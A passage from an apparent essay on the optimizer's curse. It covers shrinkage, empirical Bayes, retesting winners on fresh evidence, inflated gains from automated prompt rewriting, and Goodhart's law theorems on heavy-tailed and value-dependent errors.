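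Correction has a larger effect on Yudkowsky's ten actions, where the top score usually belongs to one of the five bad ones. Suppose the chooser knows that the true values average −$5 with a spread of $15, but doesn't know which actions are good. The precise estimates, with an error spread of $2, get a weight of 0.98, and the noisy ones, with an error spread of $100, get 0.02. The best of the precise estimates, typically about $12.30, shrinks to about $12. The best of the noisy ones, typically about $96, shrinks to about −$3. To rank first after this correction, a bad action would need an estimate of about $770. That is almost eight standard deviations above its true value of −$20, so it practically never happens.

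titotal ran a comparison in which neither group of candidates was better on average. Fifteen charities were well studied and 15 were speculative, and the true values varied equally in both groups. A donor who went by the uncorrected estimates chose a speculative charity 93 percent of the time, and about 70 percent of the time the donor chose the worse of the two groups' top scorers. Ignoring the speculative charities altogether saved nearly twice as many lives. With corrected estimates, the donor chose a well-studied charity 90 percent of the time, chose the better of the two top scorers 75 percent of the time, and did better on average than by following any of the simpler rules.

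The well-studied charities did well because accurate estimates made it possible to find the best of them. Well-studied options aren't better in general. As titotal points out, we can be very sure that buying yourself an Xbox saves no lives. If the speculative charities had a true spread of 400 instead of 100, they would also get a weight of 0.8, and their best would usually be far better than anything in the well-studied group.

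### Subtracting a penalty for noise

One shortcut that requires no prior is to subtract some multiple of each candidate's error spread from its score. Researchers proposed this for online advertisements, where the scores are predicted click rates and some predictions rest on much less data than others. The method improves at least a little on taking the highest score. But Azizzadenesheli and colleagues proved that, like taking the highest score, it can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best possible rule.

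In their setup, each of n boxes contains a hidden reward from the same unknown distribution. The chooser sees a noisy estimate of each reward and knows how noisy it is. To show how choosing the highest estimate can fail, they make the estimates extremely noisy for a few boxes and perfectly accurate for the rest. One of the noisy estimates is almost always the highest, so the chooser gets an average reward. Choosing the best of the accurately estimated boxes would have given nearly the best reward of all.

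A small penalty fails in almost the same way, since it can't offset the huge errors. A large penalty prevents this but lowers moderately noisy scores too much. For example, if we subtract three times the error spread, a well-studied charity with a score of 190 and a corrected score of 152 drops to 40, so it loses to a charity that we know for certain saves 50 lives. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues combined both problems in one set of boxes for which every multiple of the error spread fails, even one that the chooser picks after seeing the estimates. When the rewards follow an exponential distribution, the best rule's advantage over all such penalties grows with the logarithm of the number of boxes.

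The trouble with a penalty is that it takes the same amount off scores of 100 and 1,000 if they are equally noisy, and it grows only in proportion to the noise. Shrinkage instead removes a share of each score's lead over the average, and when a score is already very noisy, making it ten times noisier cuts its weight to about a hundredth of what it was.

For people who don't know the prior, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that drops the noisiest candidates and takes the highest score among the rest. The rule picks the cutoff at random because nobody knows how much noise is too much. If a share c of the candidates has low enough noise, the rule earns at least c²/20 of what someone who could see every reward would get. This worst-case guarantee is only an eightieth when half the candidates qualify, but the chooser only has to know how the estimates rank by noise. When nearly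 every estimate is extremely noisy, even a chooser who knows the prior does little better than picking at random.

### Learning the prior from the scores

The funder with six proposals estimated the prior from the same scores that the prior was going to correct. This approach is called empirical Bayes, and it works best with a lot of candidates. Bradley Efron, a statistician, examined its most elegant version in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). For scores with normal errors and an error spread of 1, the formula is

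corrected score = z + slope of log p(z) at z,

where z is the score and p(z) is the density of observed scores, that is, how common scores near z are. The true values don't appear in it at all.

If scores of 2 are much more common than scores of 4, a candidate who scores 3 is more likely to be a lucky 2 than an unlucky 4. The density is falling at 3, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the score. If the scores follow a normal curve, the slope gets steeper in proportion to the candidate's lead, and Tweedie's formula gives the same answer as Smith and Winkler's. If the scores have a heavy tail, the curve flattens far from the average, and the formula barely changes the most extreme scores. This removes one of the main problems with the simple formula, which is that it marks down real outliers too much.

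But this correction requires estimating the slope at the far end of the curve, where there are the fewest scores. Geneticists can do this because they test an enormous number of genetic variants at once for a link to a disease. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes how they sort the variants' scores into bins of equal width and use the bins to estimate the density. A committee with 20 applicants has too few scores for this and should probably use the simple formula. Efron also raised the question of which other cases are relevant to the comparison. A funder who shrinks a physics proposal's score toward the average for history proposals may be making a mistake that no formula can detect.

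With only two candidates, the method is very unstable, because a few points of luck determine whether we believe the scores or ignore them. To estimate the variance of the true values, Berman and colleagues subtract both error variances from the squared difference between the scores, then halve the result. If each score has an error spread of 2 and they differ by 6, the estimated variance is 14 and the weight is 0.78. If they differ by 3, the variance is 0.5 and the weight is 0.11. If they differ by less than 2.83, the weight is zero.

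Berman and colleagues nevertheless found that shrinkage had the lowest mean squared error when they simulated tests like those on Optimizely, a commercial A/B testing platform where most differences are small or zero. But when two versions differed by a lot, the uncorrected score was the best estimate, because there was hardly any overstatement to remove and correcting it only added error.

### Correcting the winner without a prior

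Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, developed a correction that doesn't use a prior. A winner's score must be higher than the runner-up's, so we should compare it only with scores that would also have won. Their method cuts off the normal curve of the winner's possible scores below the runner-up's score, then finds the true value for which the winner's actual score would be the median of what remains. The resulting estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, whatever the true values are. It stays close to the original score when the winner is far ahead, but can be much lower when the race was close.

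They tried it on JOBSTART, a randomised trial in the 1980s that offered training and job placement to high-school dropouts at 13 US sites. Twelve sites showed little effect on earnings. At the thirteenth, the Center for Employment Training in San Jose, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years. The Department of Labor then tested the San Jose model at 12 new sites, where participants earned $1,135 less than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

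Andrews and colleagues concluded that the optimizer's curse couldn't explain the disappointing results and that the program really had worked better in San Jose, perhaps because of its close ties with local employers. They subtracted the noise from the variation between sites and found that the true effects probably varied only a little more than half as widely as the estimates, which means a reliability of just over a quarter. In simulations with that true spread, the winning site was overrated almost 90 percent of the time, typically by nearly $2,000. But San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that correcting its actual estimate changed it by at most $3.

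Shrinkage would have given a very different answer. With a reliability of just over a quarter, the simple formula removes nearly three quarters of San Jose's lead. It assumes that true effects follow a normal curve, so it treats an outlier as mostly luck. Another trial, of single mothers from ethnic minorities, also found large benefits at San Jose, which is some independent evidence against luck. The original standard errors have been lost, so Andrews and colleagues reconstructed them. They calculated that the standard errors would have to be at least 1.72 times larger to change the conclusion, and errors that large would contradict the significance levels the trial reported.

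The method can be imprecise when the top scores are close together. Andrews and colleagues also selected neighbourhoods in the 50 largest commuting zones in the United States where poor children seemed to do best as adults. The uncorrected estimates suggested that children who grew up there would rank 12.25 percentile points higher in income than children in the neighbourhoods where families with housing vouchers typically lived. The correction reduced this to 8.19 points, but widened the average confidence interval from 1.13 points to 21.46, too wide to be much use. They therefore recommend a hybrid method that rules out the most extreme values in advance. It gave an estimate of 10.27 points with an interval 3.58 points wide, so moving still looked clearly worthwhile.

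All of this applies only to a winner that somebody has already chosen. To decide whether a noisier candidate should have won instead, the chooser needs a prior, or at least a rule like dropping the noisiest candidates.

### Objections to the correction

Chris Smith, a former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2019 that people usually can't choose a sensible prior for the decisions where they most need one. When the uncertainty is large and poorly understood, the data for estimating the two spreads doesn't exist, and people don't have to express their ignorance as a precise probability. titotal largely agrees about the data. To learn how far estimates are from the truth, we would need many cases where we know both, and those tend to be the cases where the estimates were already accurate. GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse, partly for these reasons.

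In the ten-action example, the outcome can depend heavily on the prior. If the chooser correctly assumes a true spread of $15, a bad action almost never wins. If the chooser assumes $30 instead, a bad action wins about 7 percent of the time. That rises to 57 percent at $50 and 84 percent at $100, hardly better than the 90 percent without any correction. The prior's shape also seems to matter in the neighbourhood data. In simulations, intervals from empirical Bayes with a normal prior contained the truth between 1 percent and just over 80 percent of the time, depending on the commuting zone.

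Still, leaving the scores alone is also a choice of prior. A weight of 1 is correct only if the scores have no error or if the true values vary without limit, and hardly anyone believes either about charities or job applicants. Smith's own suggestion of comparing several models has the same selection problem. If we choose the option that the most models favour, the number of models in its favour will tend to be too high because we chose it for that number.

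A chooser who can't state a prior can often work out which priors would change the choice. Suppose a well-studied charity has an estimate of 250 lives, which shrinks to 200, and a speculative one has an estimate of 600 with an error spread of 200. The speculative charity wins only if its estimate gets a weight of more than a third, which requires a true spread of more than 141 lives. It is easier to judge whether charities of that kind really differ by so much than to put an exact number on the spread. If every plausible spread leads to the same choice, the chooser doesn't need an exact number.

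Smith and Winkler's remedy assumes that the prior and the error spreads are right. Yudkowsky objects that a wide search will also find flaws in the correction. The candidates at the top of the corrected list will tend to be the ones whose noise we underestimated. Suppose someone has mislabelled one speculative charity in a field of 30 as well studied, so that its score gets a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.2. It will then come first about one time in six, which is five times its fair share, and its corrected score will be four times what it should be.

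I think the best reply is to accept this and ask how wide the search is. With 30 proposals that the same reviewers rated in the same way, a large mistake is unlikely to go unnoticed, and the funder can check the noise estimate for each. With millions of possible designs, nobody can check more than a tiny fraction, and the winner may well come from a region where the prior was only a guess. So shrinkage is a good remedy for measured noise but not for mistakes we don't know about.

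Finally, the correction can introduce new errors. titotal calls this a kind of trap, because we know least about how much to correct the candidates that need the largest corrections. If the charities share some of their errors and we treat the errors as independent, we will correct too much. The same happens if the analysts already marked down weak evidence before reporting their estimates, or if the top candidates have already been through extra checks.

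If all the scores are equally noisy, a wrong weight can't change who wins, but it does make the forecast less accurate. Suppose the right weight is 0.5. Without a correction, the forecast is too high by half the winner's lead, and any guess between 0 and 1 gives a smaller error. If the right weight is 0.8, a guess has to be above 0.6 to help. For a very reliable measure with a weight of 0.95, even a guess of 0.85 gives a worse forecast than no correction. Rough corrections are therefore safest for the noisiest measures, as long as the noise is about the same for everyone. When the noise differs between candidates, a bad guess can also pick the wrong winner, and trying several weights can show whether the ranking changes.

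## Testing the winners again on fresh evidence

Shrinkage depends on knowing how noisy the scores are, and a bad guess can make the estimates worse. Fresh evidence, meaning a measurement of the winner that played no part in choosing it, avoids the need for that guess. Because nobody picked the winner for its second score, the error in that score averages zero if it is unrelated to the error in the first.

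The estimates for the 30 speculative charities in the earlier examples have an error spread of 200 lives per million dollars. The top charity's estimate averages 457, and its true value averages 91. If a second team, just as prone to error, evaluates that charity from scratch, its estimates will also average 91. Many people would then average the two estimates and get 274, which is still three times the true value because the inflated first estimate counts for half.

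The second estimate is unbiased, but it can be badly wrong in a single case because its error spread is more than twice the charity's true value. A donor who knew the prior could shrink the first estimate alone and get a forecast with an error spread of 89. Shrinking the average of the two estimates would lower that to 82, so the second team's work would add very little. A retest of the same quality mainly helps people who don't trust their prior, though everyone would benefit from a much more accurate one.

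### Keeping the first score

Companies often run A/B tests in two stages. *Statistical Inference in Two-Stage Online Controlled Experiments with Treatment Selection and Validation* (Deng, Li and Guo, 2014) describes the practice at Microsoft's search engine Bing. The first experiment compares two to ten new versions of a feature, and the second compares only the winner with the existing version. The same users can take part in both, as long as the company randomly assigns them again. For effects below 10 percent, the correlation between the two results is then at most about 0.01.

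Reporting only the second result, as is usual, throws away data. If both stages are equally large, a plain average has a smaller mean squared error than the second result alone whenever the first result's mean squared error is less than three times the second's. With ten equally good versions, the ratio is about 2.7, so the average is slightly more accurate, even though it is too high by 0.77 standard deviations. The first stage is even more useful for deciding whether there is any improvement. In a simulation by Deng and colleagues with ten equally effective versions, a test that used both stages and allowed for the selection detected a small improvement 81 percent of the time, compared with about 68 percent for the second stage alone.

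Deng and colleagues also wanted an accurate record of what each feature had achieved, so that the company could tell which kinds of work were succeeding. *Winner's Curse* (Lee and Shen, 2018) addresses the same problem for the total effect of many features. Shen also wrote about it for Airbnb, which launched features whose experiments had significant successful results. Adding up the measured gains of launched features overstates their combined effect. In response to Shen's article, the blog post *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”* recommended a single statistical model for all the experiments, which is a form of shrinkage.

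*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) points out that this bias would remain even with infinitely many experiments if each had a limited number of users. Suppose a company tests 1,000 useless changes, each with an error spread of 0.1 percentage points, and launches the 500 or so that look positive. Its records will show a combined gain of about 40 percentage points, although the true gain is zero. With 2,000 changes, the false gain would be about 80 points.

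### How much evidence to hold back

When a second round is impossible, the chooser has to divide the existing evidence, which statisticians call sample splitting. The chooser uses one part of the data to pick the winner and the other to measure it. The estimate is unbiased, but the choice gets worse because it rests on less evidence. The following results for the speculative charities use the overstatement formula's assumptions.

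| Share of evidence held back | Winner's average true value | Error spread of the fresh estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | No fresh estimate |
| 20% | 83 | 447 |
| 50% | 68 | 283 |
| 80% | 45 | 224 |

Splitting wastes evidence here because the donor holds back some on all 30 charities and then uses only the part about the winner. A donor who can still decide what research to pay for does much better by spending 80 percent of the research budget on all 30 charities and then the other 20 percent on the winner alone. The winner's average true value is still 83, but the error spread of the fresh estimate falls from 447 to 82 because that estimate rests on 30 times as much evidence.

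The donor can do better still by retesting a shortlist. If the donor splits that last 20 percent between retests of the top three charities, then picks the one that looks best on all the evidence, the winner's average true value rises to roughly 110. It would be 91 if the donor spent everything on the first round. Retesting five charities gives about the same result as retesting three.

However, the retest scores are no longer fresh evidence once they are used to choose between the finalists. The final winner will tend to have been lucky in the second round as well, so its second score is also too high on average. A donor who needs an unbiased figure must pay for a third measurement of the final winner or go back to shrinkage.

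When there is only one dataset, cross-fitting makes fuller use of it than a single split. The analyst picks a winner using each half of the data, measures that winner on the other half, and averages the two measurements. If the halves produce different winners, the average doesn't exactly describe either one. In simulations with two versions of a product, Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting was the best way to remove the overstatement in the winner's result unless the versions differed a lot. The analyst should still use all the data to choose the winner.

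### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Many automated systems make repeated choices using the same small set of test questions. Hu and Tang, whose one-round results were used above to check the overstatement formula, also studied what happens over 20 rounds. In each round, a small Qwen language model saw its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a fixed set of 16, 64 or 256 selection questions. They measured real progress on 600 other questions that never affected the choice.

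The tasks were sorting questions by the kind of answer they call for, sorting messages from bank customers, and solving school mathematics problems. Hu and Tang wrote down their design and hypotheses before the main runs and ran each setup eight times. The final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on the selection questions than on the held-out ones when there were 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when there were 256. On the banking task, the runs with 16 questions appeared to gain 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy ended 0.6 points below where it started, a drop that could be due to chance.

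The apparent gains were so misleading partly because good rewrites were rare. In exploratory runs that scored every rewrite on the held-out questions, the first rewrite often helped. Only 4 to 39 percent of later rewrites, depending on the setting, improved on the instruction they were meant to replace.

Hu and Tang accurately predicted the average overstatement for rewrites accepted in the first round, but their prediction was too high for later ones. In the runs with 16 questions, the overstatement was 5.2 points when a rewrite replaced an earlier winner, while the same calculation would give 9.7. One possible reason is that an instruction that won by luck has an inflated score, which later rewrites have to beat. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, but they didn't isolate it as the cause.

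#### Stricter rules didn't help

Hu and Tang compared three rules that demand more evidence before accepting a rewrite with the simple greedy rule of keeping whatever scores higher. Even though so many rewrites are harmful, none of the stricter rules did better over whole runs.

A significance test at the 5 percent level was the most cautious of the three rules. With 16 questions, it accepted only two rewrites in eight runs of the smaller model on the question-sorting task, compared with 22 under the greedy rule. It lost 7.4 points of real improvement there, and 12.3 points with a larger model. The second rule shrank each measured gain using a prior from pilot runs, and ended 2.1 points below the greedy rule on average. The third chose a rewrite on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. It ended 1.6 points below the greedy rule. The last two differences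 could be due to chance, but there is no sign that either rule helped.

The third rule, sample splitting, divides 16 questions into eight for choosing and eight for confirming. Eight questions are too few to reliably detect a difference of a few points. Larger selection sets helped more on the question-sorting task, where going from 16 to 256 questions raised the smaller model's real gain from 13.7 points to 24.2. On the mathematics problems, no method gained more than 3.1 points, however many questions it used.

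#### What a small audit can do

Held-out questions were much more useful for reporting progress than for deciding what to keep. Hu and Tang compared several ways to estimate how much an instruction had improved after 19 rounds. In an audit, they scored only the starting and current instructions, on questions that were not used for selection. The typical error below is the root-mean-square error, in percentage points.

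| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average bias, 16 selection questions | Typical error, 16 selection questions | Typical error, 256 selection questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the selection questions | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 | 4.7 |
| Same score after shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Audit with 16 questions | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 | 12.3 |
| Audit with 64 questions | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
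| Audit with 128 questions | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

With 16 selection questions, a 64-question audit removed the bias and cut the typical error by almost two thirds, to 5.7 points, with a tenth as much testing as the original run. That error is still about as large as the average real gain in those runs, which was 6.2 points. Shrinkage required no extra testing and removed most of the average bias, but in particular settings it was still off by as much as 8.5 points on average. With 256 selection questions, the 64-question audit was less accurate than the biased score it was checking, so a fresh sample should be large enough to be at least as accurate as the original score.

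The same overstatement appeared in GEPA, a widely known program for improving instructions. When Hu and Tang started it from its own best result and gave it 16 validation questions, it reported improvements of 25 points on both sorting tasks, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points. Despite the inflated scores, giving GEPA more validation questions didn't make its final instructions detectably better, because the small set let it try many more candidates with the same resources.

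### Fresh evidence wears out

A held-out set stays fresh only as long as nobody uses it to make choices. In Hu and Tang's runs with 16 selection questions, the inflation averaged 7.6 points over the first three rounds, 11.8 over the next seven and 13.6 over the last ten. With 256 questions it reached only 1.7 points. These figures are adjusted for how easy the questions happened to be for the starting instruction. The same thing will happen to a held-out set if researchers look at the result, change their method and look again, because they keep the changes that happen to suit those questions, even if they never train on them.

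Public leaderboards for AI models can have this problem even if no developer sees the questions. Suppose one company privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, whose scores have an error spread of 10 points, and publishes only the best score. That score will be about 15 points too high on average. A rival that tests a single, equally good version will get an unbiased score and appear far behind. The leaderboard could fix this by retesting each published model on new questions, or reduce the damage by publishing every score.

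Drawing new selection questions each round didn't raise the final gain when Hu and Tang tried it in one exploratory setting with three runs. That is too little evidence to reject the idea, but new questions don't make a small sample any more precise. It is probably better to keep one reasonably large set for the final report and look at it only once.

### Errors that come back in the second test

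A fresh sample removes only the errors that change from one sample to the next. Reviewers who overrate polished writing will overrate it again in the retest, so polished work will still score too high.

Suppose the speculative charities' error spread of 200 combines random noise with a spread of 100 and a lasting error with a spread of 173. The lasting error differs between charities but is the same every time a given charity is evaluated, perhaps because every evaluator relies on the same flawed study of its program. The winner's first estimate averages 457, as before. A second estimate will average about 365, or 80 percent of the first, which looks reassuring even though the true value is still only 91. A better retest would use a different method or measure the outcome itself.

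#### When a wrong model checks its own predictions

This problem is especially serious when nobody can observe what would have happened under a different choice. Analysts then often build a statistical model of the outcomes, use it to find the best policy, and use a model again to predict how much the policy will help. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin found 55 papers from ten years of the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from a policy designed this way. All but two estimated those gains with a model, and 35 used the same model that was used to choose the policy.

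Training a second model on separate data solves the problem only if the models' errors are random. For example, a drug's benefit might rise steadily with the dose, reach 100 points at 99 percent of the maximum dose, and then fall to zero at the maximum. A straight line fitted to data from all doses will be very accurate overall, with a typical error of less than 6 points. An analyst using that line would choose the maximum dose and expect a benefit of 99.5 points, but the true benefit is zero. A line fitted to data from new patients will be nearly identical and give the same prediction. The analyst could discover this problem, known as extremal Goodhart, by giving a few patients the maximum dose.

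More flexible models can also fail this way. They avoid fitting noise by shifting their predictions toward simple patterns where data is scarce. Bastani and colleagues show that this can produce nearly the same bias in every sample, so a second model repeats the first model's bias. A search for the best policy will tend to select cases where both models' predictions are too optimistic.

They tested this on a simulation of refugee resettlement, in which an agency assigns each refugee to one of 43 places and hopes that as many as possible find work. They designed the simulation so that no way of matching people to places could raise the expected employment rate. Models trained on 33,000 simulated refugees nevertheless predicted large gains, of around 60 percent in the worst case. Published studies that used similar methods on real refugees had reported gains of 22 to 75 percent.

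An analyst can instead use real outcomes. If the agency previously placed people more or less at random, some refugees will have gone to the place the algorithm would have chosen for them. The analyst can look at how many of these people found work, giving more weight to those in places that received few refugees. This avoids the model's errors, but with 43 places, few refugees will have gone to the algorithm's choice, so the estimate is very noisy.

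Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, applied this check to the real data behind one of the published studies. About 34 percent of the refugees had found work, and the original model had predicted that better matching would raise that share by 13.2 percentage points. The estimate from real outcomes was 14.2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.4 to 28.8. A method that combined the model with real outcomes gave 9.6 points, with an interval from −4.5 to 23.6. Several other versions of the analysis found gains clearly above zero, some of them larger than the model had predicted. On newer data, the model predicted 8.4 points and the estimate from real outcomes was 4.3, with an interval that also included zero.

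The two papers are compatible. Bastani and colleagues said their simulation showed only that the usual method could report a large gain where none existed, and didn't prove the real policies were ineffective. Bansak and colleagues found no evidence that this had happened in their own results, and suggested their models may have been too cautious about differences between places. The real gain is probably positive, but most of the intervals are too wide to distinguish a gain of 13 points from one of 5.

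It can therefore make sense to choose a policy partly for how well a later test can check it. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) presents a method for doing this. The policy with the largest predicted gain often differs so much from past practice that little of the held-out data applies to it, so it may fail a significance test even if it works. A policy closer to past practice has a smaller predicted gain, but the data can show much more clearly whether that gain is real. The method calculates the best available compromises between predicted gain and ease of testing, and the decision-maker chooses among them.

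## Deciding how strongly to select

Raising the cutoff or considering more candidates produces a winner with a higher score. Past some point, a higher score may no longer mean a better candidate, so the chooser has to decide how strongly to select.

That point never comes if true values and independent errors both follow normal curves. Each extra point of score then adds the same amount to the expected true value, even at the top of the range. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, call such a measure inefficient but not doomed. The only reason to stop searching is the effort it takes. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises the winner's expected lead in true value by 29 percent, which may not be worth ten times the work.

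### Heavy-tailed errors

A candidate can reach a high score through merit, luck or both, and the top scorer has usually done so in the most likely way. Under the normal curve, extreme values become rare very quickly. Fewer than one in 100 of the values above four standard deviations are also above five. A high total is therefore very unlikely to come from merit or luck alone. If both have a standard deviation of 1, a candidate who scores 6 with three points of each is about 8,000 times as likely as one with six points of merit and no luck.

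A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. For example, if the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x², 64 percent of the values above 4 are also above 5. A large total is then more likely to come from one huge value than from two fairly large ones. If two strangers have a combined wealth of $2 billion, one of them probably has nearly all of it, whereas two strangers with a combined height of 14 feet are probably both about seven feet tall.

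If errors have a heavier tail than true values, an extremely high score nearly always comes from a huge error and an ordinary true value. If the two tails are equally heavy, the top score is equally likely to come almost entirely from the true value or almost entirely from error. If true values have the heavier tail, the top scorer's error hardly matters.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a formal version of this intuition for a chooser who accepts every candidate scoring at least t. As t rises, the average true value of the accepted candidates returns to the average of the whole field if three conditions hold.

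- The error is independent of the true value, and the true value has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stricter than having a heavy tail. For two independent errors, the chance that their sum exceeds a very high level must be about twice the chance that a single error does.
- The error's tail is heavier by more than a linear factor. Formally, for some p greater than 1, tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(error > t) goes to zero as t grows.

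The extra factor is needed because a candidate whose true value is near t adds about t to the total. Such candidates must therefore be more than t times rarer than the lucky ones before they stop affecting the average.

A second theorem covers light-tailed errors. If P(error > t + 1) / P(error > t) goes to zero as t grows, as it does for normal errors, and true values have no upper limit, then the expected true value of the accepted candidates grows without limit as the cutoff rises. Exponential errors lie on the boundary between the two cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, consider exponential errors with true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Raising the cutoff helps until it reaches 1, and after that makes no difference.

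#### More selection, less skill

Some selection still helps when errors are heavy-tailed. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, modelled an industry in which half the firms have a skill of 1 and half have a skill of 0. Each firm's performance is its skill plus its luck, which it draws once and keeps. The market removes the worst performers each round. Because luck never changes, many rounds of removal have the same effect as one severe cut, so we can directly calculate the share of survivors that are skilled. In the table, normal luck has a standard deviation of 1, and heavy-tailed luck follows a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, whose tail shrinks only as 1/x.

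| Firms that survive | Share skilled, normal luck | Share skilled, heavy-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% |
| Top 50% | 69% | 65% |
| Top 20% | 82% | 63% |
| Top 10% | 87% | 57% |
| Top 1% | 95% | 51% |

When luck is heavy-tailed, the best cutoff keeps the top 37.5 percent of firms, two thirds of which are skilled. Someone who studied only the top 1 percent to learn good business practice would do no better than if they picked firms at random. In simulations that replaced failed firms with new ones, Denrell and colleagues found that firms that had survived 100 rounds were less likely to be skilled than those that had survived 20.

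The problem disappeared when each firm's luck was redrawn every round. The share of skilled firms then kept rising, whatever the distribution of luck, because each round was a new test and the early, easier rounds were informative. Someone who suspects heavy-tailed errors should therefore make several moderate cuts, each based on new evidence, rather than one severe cut.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on selection when errors have a heavy tail. If the correlation between score and true value is ρ, the chooser should keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates. That means keeping at least the top 49 percent when the correlation is 0.9, and at least the top 14 percent even when it is 0.99. Keeping only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995, which hardly any real measure achieves. This rule is much too cautious for normal errors, so the chooser needs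 to know which kind of error the measure has.

If one candidate scores far above all the others, either the true values or the errors could have a heavy tail, and we often can't tell which from the scores alone. The two explanations have opposite implications for how strongly to select. Measuring that candidate again can distinguish them, unless the same error recurs in the second test.

#### Is it a catastrophe?

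Thomas and Kwa called the bad case "catastrophic Goodhart" because the result is no better than not selecting at all. One reader objected that this only leaves the chooser back at the starting point, and that a company might take the theorem as proof that selection does no harm. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model completely losing one skill while learning another. Independent errors can't push the expected result below the average of all the candidates, so a worse outcome would require a model in which the errors aren't independent.

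The objection is right about what the theorem proves, but whether an average result is harmless depends on the field. In Yudkowsky's example of ten actions, the average action was worth −$5, so choosing at random would lose money on average.

### When the error depends on the true value

Both theorems assume that errors are independent of true values. In a review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy called this assumption implausible for most of the cases people worry about. We usually choose a measure because it works under ordinary conditions, but selection then takes us outside those conditions. For example, smiles on human-looking faces are ordinarily a sign of happy people, but they wouldn't be in a world with far more lifelike dolls than people. Kosoy doesn't expect such errors to behave like independent random noise.

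Thomas and Kwa had already conceded that the assumption fails in practice. For example, an ambitious plan can turn out very well or very badly and is harder to evaluate, so its true value and its error both vary more. The dependence between true value and error can also help the chooser. For example, a correct mathematical proof may be easier to check than a vague argument.

Even light-tailed, unbiased errors can cause trouble when they depend on the true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. Candidates with true values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the rest have no error, so the best candidates' scores are perfect. The table shows the average true value of the accepted candidates in this case and in one where every candidate has errors with a standard deviation of 2.

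| Lowest score accepted | Every candidate has an error | Only middling candidates have an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 1.34 | 0.41 |

Without error, a score of 4 requires a true value of 4, which about one candidate in 30,000 has. A middling candidate with a lucky error reaches 4 far more often, so middling candidates fill the top of the list. As the cutoff rises, the average true value of those selected rises slowly toward 1, because a candidate near the top of the middling range needs a little less luck, but it can never exceed 1 by more than a tiny amount. Kwa and colleagues say that this average goes to zero. Their conclusion still holds, since with independent errors the average would grow without limit.

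The circle that illustrated the extremal mechanism earlier is another case of dependence, and its effect can be sudden. Suppose score and true value both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, but no candidate lies more than three standard deviations from the centre. Candidates who score 1 have an average true value of 0.8. The average peaks at about 1.45 at a score of 2.1, then drops to 1.28 at 2.5, 0.58 at 2.9 and zero at 3. Someone who had seen only scores below 2 would have no warning of the drop.

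#### Four possible outcomes

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sorted the possible results of ever stronger selection into four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens as the cutoff rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Scores remain correlated with true values among the selected candidates, and the expected true value goes to its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation among the selected candidates goes to zero, but the expected true value still goes to its maximum |
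| Weak | The expected true value stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The expected true value falls to its minimum |

When errors are normally distributed, the outcome is usually benign. Candidates above a very high cutoff are excellent as a group, but their scores are so similar that their order depends mostly on luck. It therefore makes sense to use the score to draw up a shortlist and something else to choose from it.

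Majka and El-Mhamdi found that normal errors are usually benign even when they are correlated with the true value. If the true value has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the expected true value above a high cutoff m is about m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c). A negative covariance often improves the result, because a good candidate then tends to get a negative error and must be even better to reach the cutoff. Raising the cutoff lowers the expected true value only if c is below −a. The score would then be negatively correlated with the true value across the whole field, so a chooser could notice the problem before selecting anyone.

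In their example of the strong outcome, errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest for the candidates with the lowest true values. True values average 1 and can't be negative. In one version, the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², and candidates who score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001. If the chance falls as 1/x³, that average is about 0.000001. A lighter tail makes the result worse here because only an even worse candidate could produce such a large error. With independent errors, a lighter tail makes the result better.

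El-Mhamdi and Hoang went further and constructed a case where the harm has no limit. The errors average zero and have the same standard deviation at every level of true value, so the score would pass the usual checks for bias and uneven noise. But the tail is heaviest for the worst candidates, and the expected true value goes to minus infinity as selection gets stronger. (They use "strong" for any case where scores and true values become negatively correlated among the top candidates, which isn't the same as Majka and El-Mhamdi's definition.)

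### Top performers who aren't the ablest

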